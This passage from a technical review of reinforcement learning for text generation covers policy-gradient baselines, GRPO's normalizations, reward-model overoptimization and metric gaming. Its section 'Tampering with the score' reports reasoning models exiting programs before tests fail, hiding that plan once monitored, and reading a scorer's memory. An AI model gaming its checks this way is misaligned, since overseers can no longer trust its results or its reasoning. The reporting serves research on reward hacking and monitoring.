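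The largest gap, on the Llama dialogue task, is the least trustworthy because PPO probably went wrong in training. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, and better tuning might have fixed the problem. The summarization result is a fairer guide. There the simple methods beat PPO by about three points and RLOO with four samples beat it by ten, though RLOO also had more samples per prompt to learn from.

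Earlier researchers had often warned that REINFORCE is too noisy for text. Ahmadian and colleagues reply that those warnings came from work on models with a random or weak starting point. A pretrained and fine-tuned language model, given a prompt, puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step. Its samples therefore vary less, and large, erratic updates are rare, so reducing variance further is not worth the added bias.

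This is plausible and fits Ranzato's failure to train from a random start, but the experiment with λ does not establish it. Critics are hard to train, so this one may well have been inaccurate, and relying less on an inaccurate critic would help however noisy the rewards were. Variance also still mattered. Going from REINFORCE to RLOO with four samples, which reduces variance without adding bias, raised the win rate by 5.8 to 8.8 points. The older advice to use a good baseline still held, and the objection to the critic is mainly an objection to bootstrapping from it.

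### Four samples under RLOO and GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* also dropped the critic and used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead. The model samples a group of answers to each question (64 in this paper). GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. With rewards from a reward model, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on a set of competition problems. The comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, so it does not show that removing the critic helped.

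Suppose a model samples four answers to one prompt, and they receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.255. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward relative to the group, and it multiplies the update.

| Reward | Mean of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage (RLOO) | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.367 | +0.533 | +0.4 | +1.57 |
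| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.533 | −0.133 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | −0.400 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

Each leave-one-out advantage is 4/3 of the corresponding difference from the group mean. With k samples the factor is k/(k−1). The other rewards add up to $k\bar r-r_i$, where $\bar r$ is the group mean, so

$$r_i-\frac{k\bar r-r_i}{k-1}=\frac{k}{k-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The group mean includes the sample's own reward, although a baseline is not supposed to depend on the sample. The identity shows that this is harmless, because it shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. Bay and Yearick (2026) give the same proof in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* and conclude that dividing by the standard deviation is the only step that changes what GRPO optimizes.

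If the four rewards in the example had been 0.54, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47, the leave-one-out advantages would be ten times smaller. GRPO's advantages would be the same because of the division, even though differences of a few hundredths in a reward model's score may be only noise.

RLOO is a clear case of transfer, with a chain of citations from 2016 to 2024. GRPO looks more like a rediscovery. *DeepSeekMath* presents the group mean as a substitute for PPO's critic that needs fewer resources, and it cites no earlier use of other samples as a baseline where it introduces the idea. But averaging several scores is such a simple idea that people may well have thought of it many times, whether or not they had heard of the captioning work.

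### Normalizing over a small sample

Researchers in translation had already run into trouble with a different kind of normalization. Minimum risk training (MRT), the method Wang and Sennrich used against hallucinations, draws a small sample S of outputs and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 within the sample. It then raises the average reward under these rescaled probabilities:

$$\tilde R=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,r(y),\qquad Q(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'\in S}\pi_\theta(y'|x)^\alpha}$$

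An exponent α below 1 flattens the probabilities. Some papers presented $\tilde R$ as an approximation to the expected reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) used a small example to prove that training on $\tilde R$ can converge to parameters that don't maximize the expected reward.

Their example has three possible outputs and one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 0.5. Output a has probability θ and reward 1. Output b has probability 2θ² and reward 0. Output c has the remaining probability and reward 0.5. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which is highest at θ = 0.25, so a correct method should on average leave θ unchanged there. The next table shows what MRT does at that point with two samples and α = 1.

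| Outputs in the sample | Probability of drawing them | Gradient for θ | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 6.3% | −0.889 | −0.056 |
| a and c | 31.3% | +0.735 | +0.230 |
| b and c | 15.6% | −0.778 | −0.122 |
| The same output twice | 46.9% | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to about +0.05, so training pushes θ past the optimum, and it settles near 0.295. This happens because MRT rescales the probabilities as if the sampled outputs were the only ones that exist. When the sample contains a and c, the gradient reflects that a larger θ favors a, but not that it also makes the worthless b more likely. When the sample contains b and c, which happens half as often, the gradient reflects the increase in b but not the increase in a. Two identical outputs give no gradient, since the rescaled probability is 1 whatever θ is.

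In this example, training settles at an expected reward of 0.5605, slightly below the optimum of 0.5625. Choshen and colleagues point out that with a different relation between θ and the probabilities, training could settle arbitrarily far from the optimum. They also suggest that the contrast between sampled outputs may speed up training, because it counters the drop in probability of outputs outside the sample. The proof shows that MRT is not guaranteed to reach the optimum, but it does not show that the method fails in practice, and MRT did raise BLEU in several experiments.

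GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises a similar question about what training maximizes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) found that the division makes some questions count for more than others, and proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is largest when half the answers are correct and small when nearly all or almost none are, so the division enlarges the advantages most on very easy and very hard questions. In a group of 64, it doubles the advantages if 32 answers are correct, but multiplies them by about eight if only one is.

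Bay and Yearick, crediting Thrampoulidis and colleagues, describe the consequence for large groups. GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, with p being the model's success rate on a question, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of p. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Under GRPO, raising the success rate by one percentage point therefore counts about 2.3 times as much on a question the model gets right 5% or 95% of the time as on one it gets right half the time.

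This fault is milder than MRT's. On a single question with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO still raises the success rate on average, and the division changes only the size of the step. The distortion appears when the model has to trade one question off against another, whereas MRT's example goes wrong with a single prompt. Both methods normalize by a quantity computed from the sample, so both optimize something other than the expected reward. But the mechanisms differ, and calling the 2025 analysis a rediscovery of the 2019 one would overstate the similarity.

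The difficulty weighting is not obviously bad either. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to the recorded success rates of Big-Math's 215,608 problems and calculated that the division raises the share of the training signal going to the easiest and hardest problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation of training on 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. The simulation cannot show which version trains better reasoners, because they modeled each prompt as a single adjustable probability, whereas training a language model on one question also changes its answers to others.

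Neither version learns from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero. With eight samples and a 5% success rate, this happens 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick put the figure at 44% across the Big-Math dataset. A variant called DAPO discards such groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

### How averaging over tokens favors long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues also objected to GRPO's second division, which is by answer length. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group, so an answer's advantage is spread across its tokens. The derivation of REINFORCE has no such step.

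If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, averaging over tokens gives each token of the short answer a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one only −0.001. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, while correct answers are favored when they are short because their tokens get a larger push. Training can then lengthen the model's wrong answers without improving them. Lambert's observation that longer reasoning goes with better performance therefore calls for some caution, because part of the lengthening may come from this averaging.

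Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. Researchers have adopted these corrections only in part. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, which weights every token in the group equally by dividing by the group's total number of tokens, but still divides by the standard deviation. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps both original divisions.

### Credit for single tokens

None of these baselines shows which part of a text raised or lowered its score. RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage. Before RLHF, researchers developed methods that assign credit to individual tokens. These methods all estimate how good an unfinished text is, and credit each token with the change it makes to that estimate.

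One way to score unfinished text is to complete it several times and average the scores of the completions, a method called Monte Carlo rollouts. Suppose a captioning model has written "a man riding a", and five random completions score 0.60 on average. If the average rises to 0.80 after the model adds "wave", the reward for that word is +0.20. If it falls to 0.20 after "horse", the reward is −0.40. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used rollouts in SeqGAN (2017) because their scores came from a network trained to recognize machine-written text, and that network could score only complete sequences.

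Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, used rollouts to train on CIDEr without a learned critic. They observed that text generation is simpler than most reinforcement learning problems, because adding a word to a prefix always produces the same new prefix, and the reward comes only at the end. The value of a prefix is therefore the average score of its completions. With five rollouts per position, the model reached a CIDEr of 115.4, compared with 112.7 for self-critical training and 113.9 for an earlier method that combined rollouts with a learned estimator.

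The evidence that token-level credit helps is mixed. Rennie and colleagues had tried two variants of self-critical training with word-by-word baselines on the same dataset and found no significant gain. Luo later gained 2.1 points on the type of model Gao and colleagues used, just by improving the baseline for whole captions. That is nearly as much as the 2.7 points from rollouts and took far less computation, although the two papers' training set-ups differed. With five rollouts at each position, a 16-word caption needs about 80 completions, and an 8,192-token answer would need more than 40,000.

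Gao and colleagues also gave credit to blocks of words, estimating values from a single most probable completion. The score was 115.1 with credit for single words, 114.6 with blocks of two and 114.5 with blocks of four, though blocks of two did slightly better on several of the other metrics. Very fine-grained credit seems to matter little, at least for captions.

*An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) trained a critic to predict the value of every possible next word. This critic had an advantage over PPO's because it received the reference translation as input, which the translation model did not. But training two networks on each other's output can be unstable, which Rennie and colleagues gave as a reason for avoiding critics.

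To make the critic's task easier, Bahdanau's team also used reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to a task that has only a final one. They scored each unfinished translation with BLEU and rewarded each word with the change in the score. For example, if a four-word translation scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.6 as each word is added, the words earn 0.1, 0.2, −0.05 and 0.35. These add up to 0.6, the score of the finished text, so the model gains nothing extra by collecting intermediate rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping, called potential-based shaping, does not change the best policy.

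Wu, Tian and colleagues tested reward shaping and a learned baseline on stronger translation models in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018). Neither made a significant difference, but they found it important to combine the reward with ordinary likelihood training, which stabilized learning. Their results gave some support, in translation, to the doubts about PPO's extra components that Ahmadian and colleagues raised for RLHF six years later.

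### Process rewards for reasoning

Long mathematical solutions revived the question of partial credit. When the only reward comes at the end, one wrong line among thousands of tokens can lose a model all of it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls this sparsity the root cause of difficulties in assigning credit. The usual remedy is a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution, so rewards come more often than once per solution but less often than once per token.

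*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses rewards for individual steps. A process reward model scores every step of every answer in the group. The algorithm normalizes each score by subtracting the mean of all the scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it.

Unlike potential-based shaping, this sum depends on the number of steps. If every step of an answer has a normalized score of +0.5, the first token gets an advantage of 2 in a four-step solution and 5 in a ten-step one. A model could therefore gain by splitting good reasoning into more steps, or by adding correct but pointless ones. Rewarding the change in the estimated chance of success, much as Bahdanau's team rewarded the change in BLEU, would remove that incentive.

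The training data for process reward models often come from rollouts. In Math-Shepherd (2023), whose procedure *DeepSeekMath* follows, Wang and colleagues sampled several completions of each partial solution and labeled a step by whether, or how often, the completions reached the right answer. SeqGAN had estimated the value of unfinished sentences in much the same way, but it did so during training, while Math-Shepherd does it beforehand and trains a network on the results. Pan and colleagues write that the use of Monte Carlo tree search to estimate step rewards originated in the work on mathematical process reward models. Their literature search starts in January 2022, so it could not have found the papers from 2017 and 2019 that used rollouts.

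It is still unclear whether dense rewards are worth the extra work. Ahmadian and colleagues found that modelling partial completions was unnecessary when the reward applied to the whole text, but they did not test intermediate rewards. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors. DeepSeek trained R1 successfully with rewards for the final result, so dense rewards are not essential.

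Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with rollouts from intermediate steps in *VinePPO* (2024), and their models solved more mathematical problems than models trained with ordinary PPO. They also found that PPO's critic distinguished poorly between good and bad steps. This supports the suspicion that the critic did badly in *Back to Basics* because its predictions were inaccurate, and suggests that better estimates of the value of unfinished text can still help. Rollouts don't require a model trained to judge individual steps, so they avoid the errors that R1's policy exploited, but each estimate requires generating several more completions.

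## Higher scores without better text in translation and summarization

Better baselines and finer credit assignment help a model score higher, but this is useful only if higher-scoring text is better. In 2016 a team at Google asked people to rate a model's translations from before and after reinforcement learning and found no improvement. A year later, a team at Salesforce trained a summarization model whose scores rose while its summaries became much harder to read.

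### Google's translation system

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained a large recurrent network by maximum likelihood until it stopped improving, then refined it with reinforcement learning. BLEU was designed for whole test sets and works poorly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four tokens shared by the output and the reference. It divides this count by the total number of such sequences in the output, then separately by the total in the reference, and takes the smaller result, so very short and very long translations both score badly. The baseline was the average reward of 15 sampled translations, and a likelihood term in the objective kept training stable.

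The table gives the English–French results. Each neural system is an ensemble that combines the predictions of eight models. People fluent in both languages rated 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
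| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

A rough calculation favors the last one. Going from the phrase-based to the neural system raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU should have added 0.14. If the two neural systems' ratings for the same sentence typically differed by about one point, the average difference over 500 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.045, so a gain of 0.14 would probably have shown up. The rate is crude because it comes from comparing two very different kinds of system, and the test could easily have missed a gain of 0.03. Still, each BLEU point gained through reinforcement learning seems to have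 raised the rating less than each point gained by building a better model.

Changing how the model searched for the best translation also achieved some of the same BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues adjusted the search to stop favoring short sentences and to penalize leaving parts of the source untranslated. On the English–French development data, this raised the likelihood-trained model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU, but the model refined with reinforcement learning only from 32.0 to 32.2. They attribute the smaller gain to reinforcement learning having already taught the model to translate the whole sentence. On English–German, refining a single model with reinforcement learning raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development data but lowered it by 0.07 on the test set.

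Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data, because the team doubted that it improved anything except BLEU.

### Fragments that raise ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles in up to 100 tokens. They used self-critical training, with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appear in the same order in the summary and the reference, even if they aren't adjacent. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

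| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 15.82 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE had the best ROUGE-1 score and by far the worst readability. Its summary of an article about a Formula One race ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1. The model trained on likelihood summarized the same article mostly in whole sentences and scored 41.6.

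The way ROUGE is calculated probably explains the fragments. In the version that Paulus and colleagues report, a summary of s words scores 2m/(s + r) if m of them match a reference of r words. Adding a word raises the expected score if its chance of matching is greater than m/(s + r), half the current score. For a summary that scores 40%, any word with more than a 20% chance of matching is worth adding. Words such as "in" and "and" can easily pass that threshold, and they count whether or not they belong to a sentence.

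The same incentive favors longer text, because adding words raises the score as long as they match at more than about half the rate of the earlier ones. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

The paper's abstract gives a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and then reports that people found the model's summaries better, but these results come from different models. People preferred the summaries from the model trained on a mixture of ROUGE and likelihood, a remedy similar to Google's.

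### A learned metric as the reward

If word-counting metrics were the problem, a metric trained on human judgements might be a better reward. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) tested this idea in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*. They used BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference and predicts the score a person would give it. BLEURT's developers had tuned it on human ratings from translation competitions.

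Shu and colleagues had their model generate ten translations of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT. They then trained the model, without REINFORCE, to widen the gap between its own scores for the translations BLEURT rated best and worst.

| Language pair | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
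| Romanian–English | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian–English | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese–English | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Although the Japanese–English model lost more than a quarter of its BLEU score, the human ratings do not support the idea that it was exploiting BLEURT's mistakes. Shu and colleagues had raters compare 50 translations from each pair of models in three of the languages. Across all three, the BLEURT-trained model had better coverage than the original model (it left out less of the content) in 23% of cases and worse coverage in 17%. It was roughly level on adequacy (24% to 22%) and fluency (21% each). On Japanese–English alone, it was slightly ahead on coverage (22% to 20%) and slightly behind on adequacy (26% to 29%).

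These ratings are weak evidence that BLEURT improved the translations. The advantage in coverage is about nine translations out of 150, which could be chance. A model trained on a version of BLEU did better on adequacy against the same starting model, winning 26% of comparisons and losing 16%. But if the BLEURT-trained model had produced nonsense, the raters would have noticed, as they did with the ROUGE-trained summaries. So a fall in an old metric doesn't prove that a model is exploiting flaws in the new one.

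Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. But BLEURT had weaknesses that harder optimization might have exploited. In an example they constructed, changing only a surname considerably changed the translation's BLEURT score.

### Copied sentences in early RLHF

The summarization finding transferred directly to RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues argue that rewards such as BLEU and ROUGE are insufficient, and quote Paulus's conclusion that optimizing a single metric can damage quality. This was one of their reasons for learning the reward from people.

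Their summarization models were nevertheless what they called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, although they learned to skip greetings and other preambles. The labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones nearly as often on news articles (84%) as on Reddit posts.

Copying did make summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. The researchers had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. However, the labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97% of the time, which supports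 the researchers' suspicion that some labelers were only checking for copying.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) repeated the work at OpenAI with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of two-way comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Summaries that only copied sentences from Reddit posts got poor ratings, and the largest tuned model copied no more than a model trained only on human-written summaries. These two results suggest that the earlier copying from Reddit posts came largely from careless labeling.

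The explanation is different for news articles, because the new labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases with a large difference. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and contained information that was not in the article in 10, so preferring the copied text was often reasonable.

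The teams of 2016 and 2017 could expose a bad metric by asking people to judge the text, because people had played no part in the reward. In RLHF the reward comes from human judgement, so a high rating from the labelers who trained a model may mean only that it has learned what they reward. Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to use the same group of labelers for training and evaluation.

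### How far a reward model can be optimized

A reward model only approximates labelers' judgements, even when the labelers are careful. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far one could be trusted by training several policies against it, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse even as the reward model's scores kept rising.

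The most heavily optimized model produced text as broken as the ROUGE-trained summaries. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Several other summaries used the same odd phrases, and most ended with a misspelled plea for help.

Stiennon and colleagues cite Paulus's team for the same effect with ROUGE, and they compared ROUGE directly with their reward model. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than choosing by the reward model, and its best result was considerably worse. ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from likelihood-trained models, but on only about 50%, the level of chance, for summaries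 from the model tuned on human feedback.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, expressed this observation as a formula. Collecting enough human labels to fit a curve would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the language model's score from the gold model.

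They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original. This is the average, over the tuned model's own outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable tuning has made each output. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the original model's score set to zero, the gold score follows

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

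for reinforcement learning, and

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β have different values in the two formulas. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimization pulls it back down.

The first formula peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gold score there is β times d. The score returns to zero when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The next table shows the shape of the curve using made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

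| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15.0 | −1.25 |

The proxy score keeps rising, so someone watching only that score would see no reason to stop. Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best score from 1.79 to 3.09. The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

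Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance. On average, the gold score then rises by three quarters of a point for each extra point of proxy score, so it grows more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think it falls in practice because optimization moves the model's output toward text unlike the proxy's training data, where the two scores are less closely related.

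This supports retraining the reward model on the policy's new output, as Ziegler's team did. ROUGE cannot be retrained in this way. If α and β stay the same in every round, splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula but did not test it, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

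Their experiment also leaves out the problem Ziegler's team had met, which is that the judge itself can be wrong. The gold model is correct by definition, so the curve shows only the harm from imitating a judge imperfectly. If the gold model had itself favored copied sentences, a policy that learned to copy would have counted as an improvement.

The curve has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiment as its closest empirical predecessor, but notes that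 that experiment gave no explicit law for the effect of collecting more preference data. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exploitation of reward-model errors as a standard reason for using a KL penalty.

### Longer answers

The best-documented error that policies exploit is a bias towards longer text. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits and checked whether their largest reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so 89% of the time when the edit lengthened the summary, as often as human judges preferred the edit, but only about 65% of the time when the edit shortened it, compared with 76% for the judges.

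The tuned models wrote longer summaries. To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each human choice from the two systems being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. When they set the lengths equal, the largest tuned model's win rate against human-written summaries fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of its advantage over the model trained only on human-written summaries. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from length, but all the summaries in this task were short. The researchers had kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, partly to limit the effect of length.

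Chatbot answers can vary much more in length. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that, in other experiments, optimized models wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, found that most of the increase in reward in three RLHF set-ups came from longer answers. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought over supervised training. The result casts doubt on the evaluation as well as the reward, because the judges who measured the improvement may have favored long answers too.

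The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms added a length correction to the training objective and found that over-optimization continued and may even have worsened. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Presumably, a policy that can no longer raise its score through one simple feature can exploit another.

Training on ROUGE-2 produced summaries that ran to the maximum length, and RLHF also favors longer answers, but the causes differ. Extra words could raise a summary's ROUGE-2 score by matching the reference. A reward model learns to favor length because longer answers in its training data were often more informative, and it then gives higher scores even to answers that are merely longer. The RLHF finding is therefore neither a transfer nor a rediscovery of the earlier one.

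### Tampering with the score

Replacing the reward model with a program that checks answers removes the errors the reward model learned, but a model that writes and runs code can sometimes access the program that scores it. The work on BLEU and ROUGE gave no reason to expect this problem, because a translation model could only output words, which a separate program then scored.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes such a case. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a reasoning model learned to make the program exit before the tests could fail. It often wrote down its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could detect it. When the researchers penalized such plans under strong optimization, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention. The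 2022 paper on over-optimization had excluded deliberate manipulation of the reward because its models were too weak for it, and had warned that the curve might not hold for models capable of it.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, counted cases of this kind in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one task, which asked for a faster program, it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned that. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR suggested the difference arose partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. The rate of cheating therefore depends heavily on what a model can see and reach.

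## Language GANs: a trained judge as the reward

A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's output moves away from the reward model's training data. Language GANs, which date from 2016, deal with this by retraining the judge throughout. In a GAN (generative adversarial network), the judge is a network called the discriminator, which learns to tell real data from samples produced by a second network, the generator. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator. The method had worked well for images, where the discriminator's gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly. A text generator cannot use such a gradient, because it chooses whole words, and changing a word slightly does not usually give another word.

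Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) got around this in *SeqGAN* with REINFORCE, which needs only the value of the reward. They wanted a reward for tasks such as poetry, where no formula like BLEU scores a text accurately. Training has four steps.

1. The generator, a recurrent network, trains by maximum likelihood on human-written text.
2. The generator writes samples, and the discriminator trains to output a probability near 1 for human text and near 0 for the samples.
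3. The generator writes new text. The reward is the discriminator's probability that the text is human-written, with rollouts to score unfinished text, and REINFORCE updates the generator.
4. The generator writes fresh samples, as many as there are human texts, and the discriminator retrains on both. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

In theory, the retraining discourages repetition. Suppose a sentence makes up a share p of the human text and a share q of the generator's output. The discriminator's training objective for that sentence is to maximize p ln D + q ln(1 − D), where D is the probability it outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

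$$D=\frac{p}{p+q}$$

If a sentence makes up 1% of both the real text and the generated text, its reward is 0.5. If the generator starts writing it half the time, the reward falls to 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, once the discriminator has been retrained. A frozen discriminator would keep giving 0.5, and against any frozen judge the generator does best by writing only the highest-scoring text.

An RLHF reward model has the same role as a discriminator but different training data. It learns which of several texts people prefer, so it can give a high score to text that is better than most human writing, whereas a discriminator rewards resemblance to the human data, including its faults. Retraining a discriminator is also much cheaper. The source of each text is already known, so the labels are free, while an RLHF team has to pay people to compare new outputs. This is probably why developers usually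 freeze the reward model or seldom refresh it, although Ziegler's team was an exception.

Yu and colleagues also found that stable training depended on how often they retrained the discriminator. When they updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, scores improved quickly at first, but the discriminator then gave an increasingly misleading signal. Training was stable when they retrained the discriminator after every pass of generator training.

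### Scores that favor repetition

Yu's team used an artificial language so that they could measure the results exactly. A recurrent network with random weights generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens. Each trained model then generated 100,000 sequences, and the researchers averaged the negative log-probability that the original network assigned to them, so lower scores are better. Maximum likelihood scored 9.04, scheduled sampling 8.99, REINFORCE with BLEU as the reward 8.95, and SeqGAN 8.74.

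This score has a flaw, which is visible when it is split into two parts. With q as the model's distribution and p as the source's,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\ln p(y)]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The KL term measures how far the model is from the source, and it is zero for a perfect copy. H(q) is the entropy of the model's output, so a model can improve its score just by writing less varied text. Suppose the source produces sentence A 40% of the time and sentences B and C 30% of the time each. A model that only writes A gets a better (lower) score than a perfect copy of the source, 0.92 compared with 1.09.

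The tests on real text had the same weakness. Yu's team computed BLEU against the whole test set, so the score was roughly the share of a model's word sequences that appeared anywhere in that set, and a model that kept repeating one good sentence would get a perfect score.

They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge 20 poems each from SeqGAN, the likelihood-trained model and human poets. The experts took 54% of SeqGAN's poems for human work, compared with 42% of the likelihood-trained model's and 60% of the real ones. This is better evidence that the individual poems had improved. The experts would presumably have noticed if all 20 poems were identical, but they could easily have missed a milder loss of variety.

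### The temperature sweep

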